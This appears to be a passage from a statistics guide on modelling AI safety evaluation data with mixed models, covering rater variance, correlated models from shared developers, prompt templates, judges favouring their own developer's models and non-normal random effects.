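*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, presents a method for measuring such differences as part of the main analysis. It uses Bayesian regressions with terms for the rater, the AI model and the item, and for the rater's interactions with the model and with the item. Individual raters are nested within two types, human and AI, so the analyst can see whether the types differ by more than the raters within them.

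In one example, two AI models answer the same 50 questions, and a person and an AI judge both score all 100 answers. A single regression then estimates which AI model is better and how much stricter the judge is than the person. The examples use simulated data, so they show how to apply the method but provide no estimates for real judges.

Dubois and colleagues also suggest treating a difference between raters as negligible if its whole interval lies within about 0.18 of zero in log-odds. This margin would be too wide for some safety thresholds. If an AI model's failure rate is exactly 10%, a shift of 0.18 moves it to 8.5% or 11.7%, which is enough to decide whether the model meets a 10% limit.

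Using a single judge with a single set of instructions doesn't allow a comparison across judges or instructions. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against checklists with known correct verdicts. KR-20, a standard reliability coefficient, mainly reflected the set of answers. It was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones, even though the judge was wrong 4.7% of the time.

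Comparing the judge's verdicts with the correct ones was much more informative. The judge accepted 10.4% of the checklist points that were missing from an answer and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. More judgements from the same judge would not remove this one-sided error. An analyst can estimate rater variance from disagreement alone, but needs labels of known quality to tell which rater is right.

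### Human raters

Human raters can disagree about safety as widely as AI judges do. In *Intersectionality in AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2024) analysed 101,286 judgements of 1,340 conversations between people and a chatbot. Between 60 and 104 raters judged each conversation "safe", "unsafe" or "unsure". In one conversation, the user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replied cheerfully. Of 96 American raters, 61 called the reply unsafe, including 70% of Black raters and 36% of White raters.

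Homan and colleagues' simplest regression is an ordinal probit model with random effects for raters and conversations and no other predictors. They report that the two random effects together explain 58.8% of the variance. If this is a share of latent variance, the two components add up to 0.588/0.412 = 1.43, because a probit model fixes the residual variance at 1. That is about 4.7 in logistic units, where the residual variance is 3.29. But the software may have calculated the percentage from the three answer categories, in which case the conversion does not hold. They do not publish the two variances separately, so readers cannot tell whether raters or conversations explain more of the variance.

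Adding race, gender, age, education and the phase of data collection raised the explained share only to 60.4%. These predictors mostly account for differences that the rater and conversation effects had already captured. The study has no rater × conversation term, although the lynching example suggests that one would be important. Letting each rater react differently to the severity of a conversation predicted the data better, but raised the explained share only from 55.0% to 55.2%.

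These data could be used to estimate the missing rater and conversation variances. In the last phase of collection, 104 raters each judged the same 350 conversations, giving a fully crossed table of 36,400 judgements. Later work fitted a many-facet Rasch model to this table, as a logistic mixed model with rater and conversation effects, but it too gives the demographic effects without the two variances. With 104 raters, the estimated rater variance would have a relative standard error of about 14%, compared with 100% for three raters. All the conversations involve one chatbot, so they cannot be used to estimate the variance among AI models.

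Raters who follow a detailed standard can agree much better. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), nine reviewers labelled 40 responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around an AI model's safeguards. They scored whether a response treated the harmful behaviour as acceptable and whether it helped the user carry it out. Fixed rules then turned the two scores into a verdict. Inter-rater reliability was 0.88 for the verdict but 0.54 and 0.63 for the two scores. Reviewers who gave different scores often reached the same verdict because several combinations of scores lead to it.

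Because the nine reviewers' verdicts agreed closely on 40 responses, the team gave each of the other 819 to a single reviewer. This saved a lot of work, but 40 responses are a small sample, and the reviewers may have agreed partly because many of those cases were easy. If a reviewer read one of the 819 responses in an unusual way, no second verdict offset that reading in the label, and these labels were later used to choose and calibrate the AI judges.

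### How much prompt families differ

Published safety studies usually report failure rates by category, but not the variance between categories. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* applies logistic mixed models to results from only one AI model, GPT-5.3 Instant, on 198 questions from BBQ, a test of social bias, and 203 from SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice safety questions. The study reports odds ratios for web search and for the chat interface, but not the variance of its only random effect, which is for prompts.

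The odds ratios nevertheless allow a rough estimate of the prompt variance. On SafetyBench, turning on search lowered the accuracy of responses from the programming interface from 88.5% to 80.6%, a fall of 0.62 in log-odds. The mixed model estimates a fall of 1.73 for any one prompt, 2.8 times as large. By the approximation that relates average log-odds to the log-odds of a typical case, this ratio implies a prompt variance of about

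(2.8² − 1)/0.346 ≈ 20

The same calculation for BBQ gives about 11. Using the effect of the chat interface instead gives 19 and 13. With variances this large, the AI model would answer most prompts correctly almost every time or incorrectly almost every time. Repeated runs support this, since only 6% to 21% of prompts got different answers across three runs, depending on the benchmark and settings.

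These variances are far larger than the 2.25 for items in the invented evaluation, partly because they combine several terms. With one AI model and no family term, the prompt variance includes differences between families, differences between items and weaknesses specific to GPT-5.3 Instant. The researchers drew equal numbers of questions from 11 bias categories and seven safety categories, so adding a random effect for category to the existing data would separate the variance between families from the rest.

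Zhang's category rates give a rough idea of how large a family variance might be. Their variance is about 1.4 on the log-odds scale, after excluding harassment, which had a rate of zero. With only six categories, even perfectly measured rates would give an interval for the variance of about 0.6 to 9. The data also contain a discrepancy, since the category rates average 9.4% when weighted by number of items, but the six AI models' rates average 12.2%. The estimate is therefore good enough to show that families can differ substantially, but not to plan an evaluation.

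Family differences also depend on how the request is made. Maple and colleagues gave eight AI models the same 264 prompts from 11 hazard categories, first unchanged and then rewritten with 11 kinds of jailbreak. The rate of unsafe responses rose from 11.1% to 18.7%, with the largest increases for violent crimes and indiscriminate weapons. In some categories, such as child sexual exploitation, models hardly ever gave unsafe responses to plain prompts but did so more often under jailbreaks. A family variance estimated from plain prompts would therefore poorly predict how much the same families differ under jailbreaks.

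Judges complicate these comparisons because they can make more mistakes on one family than on another. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) points out that a new attack may look successful because it elicits more harmful responses or because it is better at fooling the judge. Maple and colleagues found that their AI judges tended to label safe responses unsafe. If they do so more often for responses to jailbreaks, part of the rise from 11.1% to 18.7% comes from the judges' errors. Estimating this requires a rater × family term, and therefore several raters for each family.

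### The smallest study with all three factors

No published logistic fit appears to include AI models, prompt families and raters together on safety data. The nearest studies each leave out at least one of them:

| Study | AI models | Prompt families | Raters | Type of fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messing | four, counted as part of the items | hazard categories | three AI judges | linear |
| Gautam and colleagues | yes | none, one fixed set of scenarios | several AI judges | linear |
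| Homan and colleagues | one chatbot | none | over 250 people | ordinal probit |
| *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* | one | none | none, answer key | logistic |

The size of the missing study depends mainly on the number of levels. Each factor needs about 20 levels for a relative standard error of about a third, even with perfectly observed effects. A suitable design has 20 AI models, 20 prompt families with five items each, and 20 raters. Every AI model answers all 100 items once, which gives 2,000 responses. Two raters judge each response, for a total of 4,000 judgements, or 200 per rater. At two minutes per judgement, each rater would need about seven hours.

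The assignment of raters matters as much as their number. Each rater should judge two AI models' answers to every item, with the pairs of AI models changing from item to item so that every rater sees each AI model ten times. Each rater also judges ten responses to prompts from each family. This design can estimate the three main variances, the item variance and all the two-way interactions, including rater × family. It cannot separate an AI model's lasting weakness on an item from bad luck in a single response, because that would require the AI models to answer some items more than once.

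With the variances of the invented evaluation, the relative standard errors would be roughly 40% for AI models and raters and 50% for families. The family estimate is less precise because five items measure a family only roughly. These figures assume a failure rate of about 16%. At a rate of 1%, the whole study would contain only about 40 failures. The evaluators should therefore choose prompts that some AI models fail fairly often, and simulate the design first.

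With about 540 more judgements, MLCommons could have obtained a smaller dataset in which AI models, prompt families and raters were all crossed. Its nine raters made 1,179 judgements of 859 labelled responses, which came from 12 AI models, 15 original prompts and ten kinds of jailbreak. Giving every response to two raters in a balanced rotation would have taken 1,718 judgements, and each kind of jailbreak could have been treated as a prompt family. However, with only nine to 12 levels per factor, the relative standard errors of the variance estimates would be at least 43% to 50%.

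## When the random effects are not independent

With 20 AI models, the estimated variance among models has a relative standard error of about a third only if the models are independent draws. In practice, several will share a developer, many prompts will be rewrites of others, and some AI judges will come from the companies whose models they judge. The standard formula ignores these dependencies unless the analyst adds terms for them.

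### AI models that share a developer

Two AI models from one developer often start from the same base, learn from overlapping data and go through similar safety training. Suppose the 12 AI models in the invented evaluation come from three developers, four from each, and the effects of two AI models from the same developer have a correlation of 0.7. On average, the variance among the 12 equals the true variance minus the average covariance between pairs. Of the 66 pairs, 18 share a developer, so

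expected sample variance = 0.64 × (1 − 18/66 × 0.7) = 0.64 × 0.81 = 0.52

The loss of precision is worse than this bias. Kish's formula, from survey sampling, gives the number of independent cases that would determine an average as well as *n* correlated ones:

effective number = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1) × average correlation]

The average correlation over all 66 pairs of AI models is 0.19, so the 12 models provide about as much information about the average safety of current AI models as 3.9 independent ones would. The correlation also raises the relative standard error of the variance estimate from 43% to 71%, which is about what five independent models would give.

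The ranking reliability of 0.91 applies to AI models drawn from the whole population. Reliability is lower for a developer choosing between its own releases, because the variance among them is only 0.3 × 0.64 = 0.19. With the same error variance, the reliability of ranking them is 0.19/(0.19 + 0.06) = 0.76.

Safety data suggest that the correlation can be high. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) reports how seven AI models responded to 6,000 prompts. Google's three Gemma models had harmful response rates of 5.1% to 6.2%, while Meta's Llama models averaged 2.1% and Alibaba's Qwen models 2.4%. In log-odds, the standard deviation is 0.11 among the three Gemma models and 0.55 among the three developer averages. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) also found that refusal and compliance vary less within a line of AI models, even across several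 generations, than between lines.

Related AI models can share particular weaknesses as well as overall safety. In the Gemma data, 43 prompts caused failures in all three Gemma models and no others, while only 18 caused failures in all seven AI models. Gemma's higher failure rate explains some of this, but the pattern suggests that the AI model × item effects are correlated too.

The largest measurements of shared errors come from capability tests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two AI models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 AI models on one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. Among 349 on another, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. On the second leaderboard, sharing a company added 6.6 percentage points and sharing an architecture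 added 7.6. More accurate AI models also agreed more in their errors, even across companies. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so the differences between pairs are better evidence of relatedness than the overall level of agreement.

Raw correlations can also exaggerate the problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of AI models from three developers. Much of this correlation could come from questions that were hard for all the models, and a mixed model already accounts for that difficulty with its item term. The independence assumption fails only if errors remain correlated after allowing for item difficulty.

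*A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (Kuai, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether two AI models fail the same items more often than independent models would. It estimates each item's difficulty from the other AI models' results and predicts how often each of the two should fail it. If the predictions are 20% and 10%, independent models would both fail 2% of the time. The test adds up the joint failures in excess of this expected rate over all items, giving more weight to easy ones, and compares the total with simulated independent results.

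Kuai and colleagues studied 18 AI models from six developers and found strong links between models from the same developer, particularly Llama models, and some links between recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For each pair, the results of the other 16 models give only a rough estimate of an item's difficulty, so the links may partly reflect difficulty that the adjustment missed. A safety evaluator can apply the same test to harmful responses, but with few failures it will detect only the strongest links.

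### Developer terms and relatedness matrices

The simplest remedy is to split the AI model effect in two with `(1 | developer) + (1 | ai_model)`. In the example, the developer variance is 0.45 and the variance between AI models from the same developer is 0.19. Linguists have the same problem with related languages. In *Computational Typology* (2025), adding an effect for each language family to the effect for each language greatly improved the fit, with a log Bayes factor of about 170.

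But three developers provide as little information about a variance as three raters do. Treating developers as fixed effects avoids estimating the variance among them, though the results then apply only to those three.

Developers also build on each other's work. DeepSeek's R1 Distill Llama 70B, for example, combines Meta's Llama with training on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1. A developer term treats it as related only to other DeepSeek models. Biologists who compare species use a phylogenetic mixed model, which replaces the independent effects with

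*u* ~ Normal(0, σ²*A*)

where *A* is a matrix of correlations based on shared ancestry. An analyst could set up this matrix for three AI models:

| | Llama 3.3 70B | R1 Distill Llama 70B | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| R1 Distill Llama 70B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

In brms, the term is `(1 | gr(lineage, cov = A))`, where `lineage` is a copy of the `ai_model` column. Keeping `(1 | ai_model)` as well allows each AI model some variation that its ancestry does not explain.

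The matrix *A* can represent two parents, but someone has to choose its entries, such as the 0.5s. Biologists can estimate ancestry from DNA, but AI developers often keep their training data secret. The analyst could estimate *A* from shared errors on a separate benchmark. Estimating it from the evaluation itself would use the same data twice and make the fit look better than it is. Unless the lineages are well documented, a developer term is easier to defend, and fitting the model with a few plausible matrices can show how much the answer depends on the choice.

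Refitting without one developer at a time is a useful check with any of these terms. If removing one developer changes the AI model variance a lot, the estimate mostly describes that developer. The refits of the agent leaderboard data left out one AI model at a time, which is a weaker test because its close relatives stay in the data. With three developers, each refit uses only two, so even stable results are weak evidence about a fourth developer.

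Large collections of AI models need this check too. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Many are modified copies of a few base models, so treating them as independent overstates the precision of the results.

### Items that share a template

Evaluators often produce items by rewriting a few originals or filling in a template. Suppose each family of 20 items in the invented evaluation consists of five templates with four wordings each, and templates account for 80% of the item variance. Without a template term, the model would on average estimate the item variance as 1.97 instead of 2.25 and the family variance as 1.28 instead of 1.00, because some of the similarity between items from the same template would be counted as similarity across the whole family.

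Dependence has little effect on the ranking of AI models, because differences between families are already the main source of error. If the AI model × item effects follow the same pattern, ranking reliability falls only from 0.91 to 0.90. The estimated failure rate for a single family becomes much less precise. For role-play, the standard error that items contribute to the average log-odds rises from 0.34 to 0.62, because the 20 prompts provide only as much information as about six independent ones.

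If the evaluators recorded the templates, they can add `(1 | template)` and `(1 | ai_model:template)`. Otherwise, they have to work out which prompts belong together. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2025; later an ICML 2026 workshop paper) does this with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The paper first tests 15 benchmarks or parts of benchmarks for clustering, including three parts of HarmBench. All 15 scored above 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 means no clustering and 1 means strong clustering.

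Their Bayesian hierarchical model treats the number of clusters as unknown. For each possible number, it clusters the prompts with the most similar embeddings and gives each cluster a single success probability. It gives more weight to groupings that explain the results better, and the overall score is an average that counts every cluster equally.

Llewellyn and colleagues tried this on four sets of adversarial prompts and two small AI models, running each combination 25 times. Errors in predicting results for held-out prompts fell by 4% to 73%. The usual methods overstated the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

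These gains probably overstate how much a safety evaluator would gain by adding clusters to an ordinary mixed model. The comparison methods either gave all prompts the same success probability or treated every prompt separately, and none used a random effect for items. The new method also assumes that all prompts in a cluster are equally hard. A template effect with item effects nested within it is more realistic, because one wording may succeed where another fails.

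Counting clusters equally also changes what the score means. In one case, the estimated rate fell from 31% to about 26% because large clusters lost influence. Equal weighting is better if the duplicates are accidental, but the original weighting is better if the evaluators included many versions of one attack because users often meet it.

Prompts with similar meanings do not always fail together, and two very different texts may exploit the same weakness. A more direct check applies the test of Kuai and colleagues to pairs of items instead of pairs of AI models. If the same AI models fail both items more often than their overall safety predicts, the items belong together whatever their wording.

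### Items chosen because an AI model failed them

Evaluators often discard prompts that current AI models handle safely, because such prompts reveal little. Suppose they write 1,000 candidates and keep the roughly 150 that AI model C fails. They then run C again and also test D, which is exactly as safe as C on the full set. Under the invented variances, if 60% of the AI model × item variance comes from lasting weaknesses, D fails about 32% of the kept items and C about 40%.

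Both rates exceed the original 15% because the kept items are harder for every AI model. C does worse than D because the evaluators also selected for C's particular weaknesses. A mixed model fitted only to the kept items will attribute much of that gap to the AI model term, making C appear less safe. Adding more items chosen in the same way would make this wrong conclusion look more certain.

Leaving C out of the comparison removes the most obvious part of the bias, but models related to C may share its weaknesses. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese medical safety benchmark, used AI models to write and filter its questions. Claude models scored lower on questions that Claude had written, and the Claude version used in the filtering did not outperform the other Claude models. The study still could not rule out a filtering effect, because the models it tested shared training lineage with those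 that did the filtering.

The best remedy is to keep the results for the discarded candidates. If C's 1,000 original results stay in the table, whether a result for D is missing depends only on results the analyst can see. The likelihood then accounts for the selection, provided the rest of the mixed model is right. If the evaluators deleted the discarded items, they can write a new random set of candidates and test every AI model on all of them. A larger gap between C and D on the old items than on the new ones would reveal the bias.

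Adaptive testing is acceptable for the same reason. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) chooses items according to an AI model's estimated ability, so two AI models may answer quite different items, and their raw scores are not comparable. But the choice of items depends only on recorded answers and known item difficulties.

Gaps in older benchmarks are harder to handle. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (Kang, 2026) used simulations to show that simple averages can misrank systems when tables have gaps and items differ in difficulty. An item term helps, but it assumes that an item's difficulty is unrelated to which AI models answered it. If only the newest AI models answered the newest and hardest items, partial pooling will underestimate how hard those items were, and the new AI models will look worse than they are. Adding the items' release date as a fixed effect corrects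 for the average difference in difficulty between older and newer items.

Neither method works when people choose prompts for reasons they do not record, as red teamers may when they look for one AI model's weaknesses. The analyst cannot learn how the other AI models would have responded to those prompts by adding a term to the mixed model.

### Judges that favour their own developer

The rater × AI model term allows a judge to be more lenient towards some AI models than others, but it assumes that these deviations average zero and are independent of one another. If judges favour their own developer's AI models, the deviations for those pairs are all towards leniency.

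A judge may prefer its relatives' answers simply because they are better, which makes this hard to measure. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), judges from four lines of open-weight AI models chose the better of two answers. Every judge compared every pair of lines in both orders, which gave 9,312 judgements. No judge saw its own answers. The table shows how often each line won, counting ties as half a win.

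| Line | Wins with its own judge | Wins with the other judges | Difference (points) | Own line minus other lines, same judge (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 | 16.0 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 | −0.4 |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 | 5.7 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 | 5.6 |

The last column is a misleading measure of favouritism, though an obvious one, because it also reflects the quality of the answers. It makes the Qwen judge look heavily biased and the Yi judge fair, but the other judges also rated Qwen's answers highly and Yi's poorly. The fourth column removes the difference in quality by comparing different judges of the same answers, and it shows that the Qwen and Yi judges favour their relatives equally.

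A mixed model can correct for this with a fixed effect, `same_developer`, which equals 1 when the judge and the AI model share a developer. Awuni and colleagues estimated this effect at 0.30 in log-odds after controlling for answer quality, length and other features. If a safety judge were equally lenient toward its own developer's AI models, one with a failure rate of 10% would appear to fail 7.6% of the time. Choosing between two answers is a different task from labelling one unsafe, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

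A judge might also favor its relatives' answers because they have real strengths that other judges miss. On 248 comparisons where two people agreed on a verdict, adding that verdict to the regression left the effect almost unchanged, at 0.38 compared with 0.37 without it. This makes real quality a less likely explanation. But the two people agreed on only two thirds of all comparisons, so their verdicts are an imprecise measure of quality.

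The regression in *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) predicts a judge's score from the human score for the same answer, the judge's general leniency, and separate terms for the judge's own answers and those of related models. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured both their own answers and those of related models, while Llama 3 8B scored its own answers more harshly. A single `same_developer` effect would average over such differences, but with enough judges the analyst can let the effect vary between them.

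Hiding the name of the AI model that wrote an answer doesn't solve the problem, because a judge can favour models from its own developer without recognising them. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every AI judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and revealing the names reduced this preference by only about 8%. Awuni and colleagues found that judges prefer text they can easily predict, and that controlling for this reduced the same-developer effect by 61%.

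A panel with one judge from each developer gives every AI model one related judge, so the rankings are roughly fair if the judges are equally biased. The failure rates would still be too low, so judges from companies with no AI model in the test are a better choice for a safety threshold.

### More than one kind of safety

In the invented evaluation, each AI model has a single effect and an independent deviation for each prompt family. This implies the same correlation between any two families, 0.64/(0.64 + 0.49) = 0.57, so an AI model that is safer than average on one family should tend to be safer than average on every other.

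This fails badly when an evaluation includes both harmful requests, where answering is the failure, and harmless requests that look suspicious, where refusing is the failure. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected responses from 192 AI models to eight safety benchmarks. Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both use harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. Each correlated at about −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard, which tests for needless refusals.

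If five of the ten families in the invented evaluation resemble HarmBench and five resemble OR-Bench-Hard, with those correlations, the average correlation between families is about 0.01. The mixed model's estimate of the AI model variance would be close to zero, and its estimate of the AI model × family variance would be large. An analyst might conclude that AI models hardly differ in safety, even though they differ a great deal in how readily they refuse.

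The study used item response theory, which extends Rasch's model, where a person term and an item term are added together. Each item has a difficulty and a discrimination, which describes how sharply the item separates safe AI models from unsafe ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated one score per AI model on each benchmark, then looked for underlying factors that could explain the correlations among the eight scores. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%.

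They call the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Refusal strictness had a correlation of 0.01 with truthfulness and 0.65 with contextual harm. The evidence for more than one factor is strong, but the evidence for a third is weaker. Some criteria supported three factors, while others supported two, including one applied directly to the individual items. The robust conclusion, according to the study, is that there are at least two factors.

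The 192 AI models in this study are also related. They come from 36 developers, and 36 of them are from Alibaba, but the factor analysis treats them as independent. If models from the same developer have a correlation of 0.7, Kish's formula implies that the 192 models estimate an average about as precisely as 18 independent ones would. The researchers checked item discriminations by splitting the models into random halves, which put models from the same developer in both halves. The checks may therefore overstate how well the results would hold for a new developer. Splitting the data by developer would be a stricter test.

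Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) found a different pair of dimensions, safety and general reasoning, in the results of 100 AI models on 16 benchmarks. Six of those benchmarks test reasoning, which explains why a reasoning dimension appeared. The more surprising result is where some safety benchmarks fell:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with reasoning | Correlation with safety (size) |
|---|---|---|---|
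| HarmBench | harmful requests | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| XSTest | harmful requests and needless refusals | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| BBQ | social bias | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| WMDP | lack of dangerous knowledge | −0.89 | 0.21 |

A low BBQ score may therefore reflect an AI model's reasoning more than its safety. On WMDP, ignorance counts as safe, so more capable AI models score worse. Results on HarmBench's copyright items also tracked reasoning more than safety, and the judge's wording mattered most for these items in Zhang's experiment. Evaluators should probably analyse the copyright items separately.

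Ai2 used only AI models released by March 2025 and warns that other benchmarks could produce other dimensions. Its method correctly predicted 79% of held-out answers, compared with 70% for a method that used only the AI model's overall benchmark score. But the simple average predicted AI models' rankings on held-out items slightly better. Using several dimensions is useful for explaining failures, but less so for only ranking AI models on more items of the same kind.

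The equivalent in a mixed model is to give each AI model several correlated effects. If `request_type` is "harmful" or "harmless", the term `(0 + request_type | ai_model)` has three parameters, a variance for each type and the correlation between them. Separate effects for all ten families would need 55 parameters, far too many for 12 AI models. Even a single correlation is imprecise with so few. If the 12 AI models are independent, an observed correlation of −0.7 has a 95% interval from about −0.91 to −0.21.

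Letting items differ in discrimination is more demanding. In the eight-benchmark study, discrimination varied about tenfold within each benchmark. But when the researchers fitted random halves of the AI models separately, the 25 most discriminating AdvBench items in one half kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination in the other. Prior distributions that discouraged extreme values raised that figure to 68%. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) ran 18,000 simulation conditions and found that the faster estimation methods can give unreliable rankings and item estimates when AI models are few or not normally distributed. A dozen AI models are enough for two request types at most, and too few to estimate each item's discrimination.

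### Choosing terms, and problems that no term can fix

| Violation | Remedy | What the data must contain |
|---|---|---|
| AI models share a developer | `(1 \| developer)` | many developers, some with several AI models |
| AI models share ancestry across developers | `(1 \| gr(lineage, cov = A))` | a credible family tree |
| Items share a template | `(1 \| template)` and `(1 \| ai_model:template)` | many templates, several items in each |
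| Evaluators kept items that an AI model failed | keep the discarded results | results for all candidates |
| Judges favour their own developer | `same_developer` | judges from several developers for the same responses |
| AI models differ in several kinds of safety | `(0 + request_type \| ai_model)` | many AI models, few request types |

With 12 AI models from three developers, an analyst cannot estimate all of these reliably. The template terms and the `same_developer` effect are the safest additions, because an evaluation usually has many templates and the favouritism effect is a single number. Separating harmful from harmless requests is also worthwhile when a test contains both, even if this means fitting two mixed models. Treating developers as fixed and leaving out one at a time is more defensible than relying on a variance estimated from three.

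Some designs don't provide the data to estimate an extra term. If each developer contributes only one AI model, developer effects can't be separated from AI model effects. If every AI model in the test learned the same bad habit from the same public data, the effect of that habit can't be separated from item difficulty.

Mistakes shared by all the judges are the most serious case, because a larger panel seems to protect against them but does not. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, compared nine AI judges from seven developers with labels from 100 people per item, on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so by Kish's formula the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and the best single judge on 71.8%. Differences in item difficulty, measured by human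 disagreement, explained little of the shortfall. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 judge configurations for product data were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model line and 0.34 between judges from different lines.

A mixed model treats such shared mistakes as agreement. Kuai and colleagues found that judges approved more wrong answers from AI models whose errors resembled their own, so a panel's wrong passes may be concentrated among models related to its judges. The evaluators should therefore have people check a random sample of the responses, including ones that every judge passed.

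## When the random effects are not normally distributed

A normal distribution of item effects implies that most items lie near the average and that very easy and very hard items are about equally rare. Safety data often look different, with many harmful prompts refused by every AI model and a few that most models comply with. One AI model may also refuse nearly everything, and a few raters may be far stricter than the rest.

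### Floors, ceilings and outliers

An item that no AI model fails is at the floor of the scale. If 12 AI models each answer it once without failing, its failure rate could be one in a million or as high as about 22%. Where the estimate falls within that range depends largely on the assumed distribution of the random effects. An item that every AI model fails is at the ceiling, where the same problem arises in reverse.

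Agent tests also have floor effects. Hardy and colleagues used a second dataset, the Harbor Index, with 82 difficult tasks. Five of its benchmarks contributed six tasks in total, and none of the 18 combinations of AI model and scaffold solved any of them, so these tasks cannot help to rank the AI models.

Litière, Alonso and Molenberghs (2007), in *Type I and Type II Error Under Random-effects Misspecification*, analysed similar data from a medical trial, in which doctors assessed 128 patients with schizophrenia up to six times. In the control group, 75% of patients never had a good result, compared with 56% in the treatment group. A logistic mixed model with normal patient effects estimated their variance at 21, so a patient one standard deviation above average would have about 100 times the average patient's odds of a good result.

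A single outlier can also distort a variance component. Suppose the variance among 11 of the 12 AI models in the invented evaluation is 0.64, and the twelfth refuses so often that its log-odds of failing are 5 below the others' average. The variance among all 12 is then about 2.7, which raises the AI models' latent share from 7% to 24% and ranking reliability from 0.91 to 0.98, but the other 11 are no easier to rank.

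### An example with two kinds of items

Suppose 80% of items have log-odds of failure of −5, a failure rate of 0.7%, and 20% have log-odds of 0, a failure rate of 50%. The log-odds then have a mean of −4 and a variance of 4, and the average failure rate is 10.5%. A normal distribution with the same mean and variance gives an average failure rate of about 7%. It also puts 6.7% of items above a failure rate of 27%, when 20% of items are actually above it.

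Software would not choose that normal distribution, though, because it never observes the log-odds. If 12 equally safe AI models each answer every item once and the labels contain no errors, maximum likelihood would give approximately the last column of this table:

| | True items | Normal with the same mean and variance | Normal fitted to 12 answers per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean log-odds | −4 | −4 | −5.3 |
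| Variance | 4 | 4 | 13 |
| Average failure rate | 10.5% | 6.8% | 9.5% |
| Items that fail more than 27% of the time | 20% | 6.7% | 12% |
| Items that fail more than 50% of the time | 0% | 2.3% | 7% |
| Items' latent share | 55% | 55% | 80% |

The fitted normal gets the failure rate nearly right but overstates the variance more than threefold. It must extend far enough right to include the hard items, and the data hardly limit how far it extends left, because items at −5 and −10 both usually pass all 12 times. The distortion is smaller on the probability scale, where the fitted item share is 52% instead of 41%.

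The error also depends on the number of answers per item. With two, the estimated variance would be about 7.5. With thousands, it would approach the true value of 4, because each item's failure rate would give its log-odds almost exactly.

### The dispute over robustness

Statisticians have disagreed for decades about how much a wrong shape matters. Litière, Alonso and Molenberghs (2008), in *The impact of a misspecified random-effects distribution on the estimation*, reported serious bias. They simulated yes/no outcomes for patients observed at six times, with patient effects from nine distributions and variances of 1, 4, 16 and 32. They created 500 data sets for each setting and always fitted a normal distribution. The table gives the median variance estimates with 1,600 patients for six of the shapes, and the latent shares they imply:

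| True shape | Estimate when the variance is 4 | Latent share (true value 55%) | Estimate when the variance is 16 | Latent share (true value 83%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3.98 | 55% | 15.93 | 83% |
| Two equally likely values | 4.39 | 57% | 19.82 | 86% |
| Exponential | 5.47 | 62% | 21.67 | 87% |
| Lognormal | 4.35 | 57% | 9.81 | 75% |
| Lopsided mixture of two normals | 2.16 | 40% | 6.26 | 66% |
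| Power function | 1.99 | 38% | 6.21 | 65% |

Adding patients did not bring the estimated variance closer to the true value. For the lopsided mixture with a true variance of 4, the median estimate was 2.17 with 25 patients and 2.16 with 1,600. Even when the true variance was 1, the estimates with 1,600 patients ranged from 0.66 to 1.46, depending on the shape of the random-effects distribution.

McCulloch and Neuhaus (2011) defended the normal assumption in *Misspecifying the Shape of a Random Effects Distribution*. They simulated 200 clusters, such as patients, with 2 to 40 observations each. The cluster effects had a variance of 1 and came from a very skewed, heavy-tailed distribution. When they fitted a model that assumed normal effects, the bias was under 10% for the intercept and under 5% for a predictor that differed between clusters. It was close to zero for a predictor that varied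 within clusters, and negligible for the logarithm of the random effects' standard deviation.

McCulloch and Neuhaus also objected to the method behind some of the worrying results. In the 2007 study, Litière and colleagues had found that the chance of detecting a real treatment effect could fall from about 70% when patient effects were normal to 20% when they followed a power function distribution. But that comparison changes the true distribution, and very skewed patient effects may make a treatment effect harder to detect even when the analyst assumes the right shape. McCulloch and Neuhaus report that when they kept the true distribution fixed and changed only the assumed one, the wrong assumption hardly affected the chance of detection, except in small samples with variances of 16 or 32.

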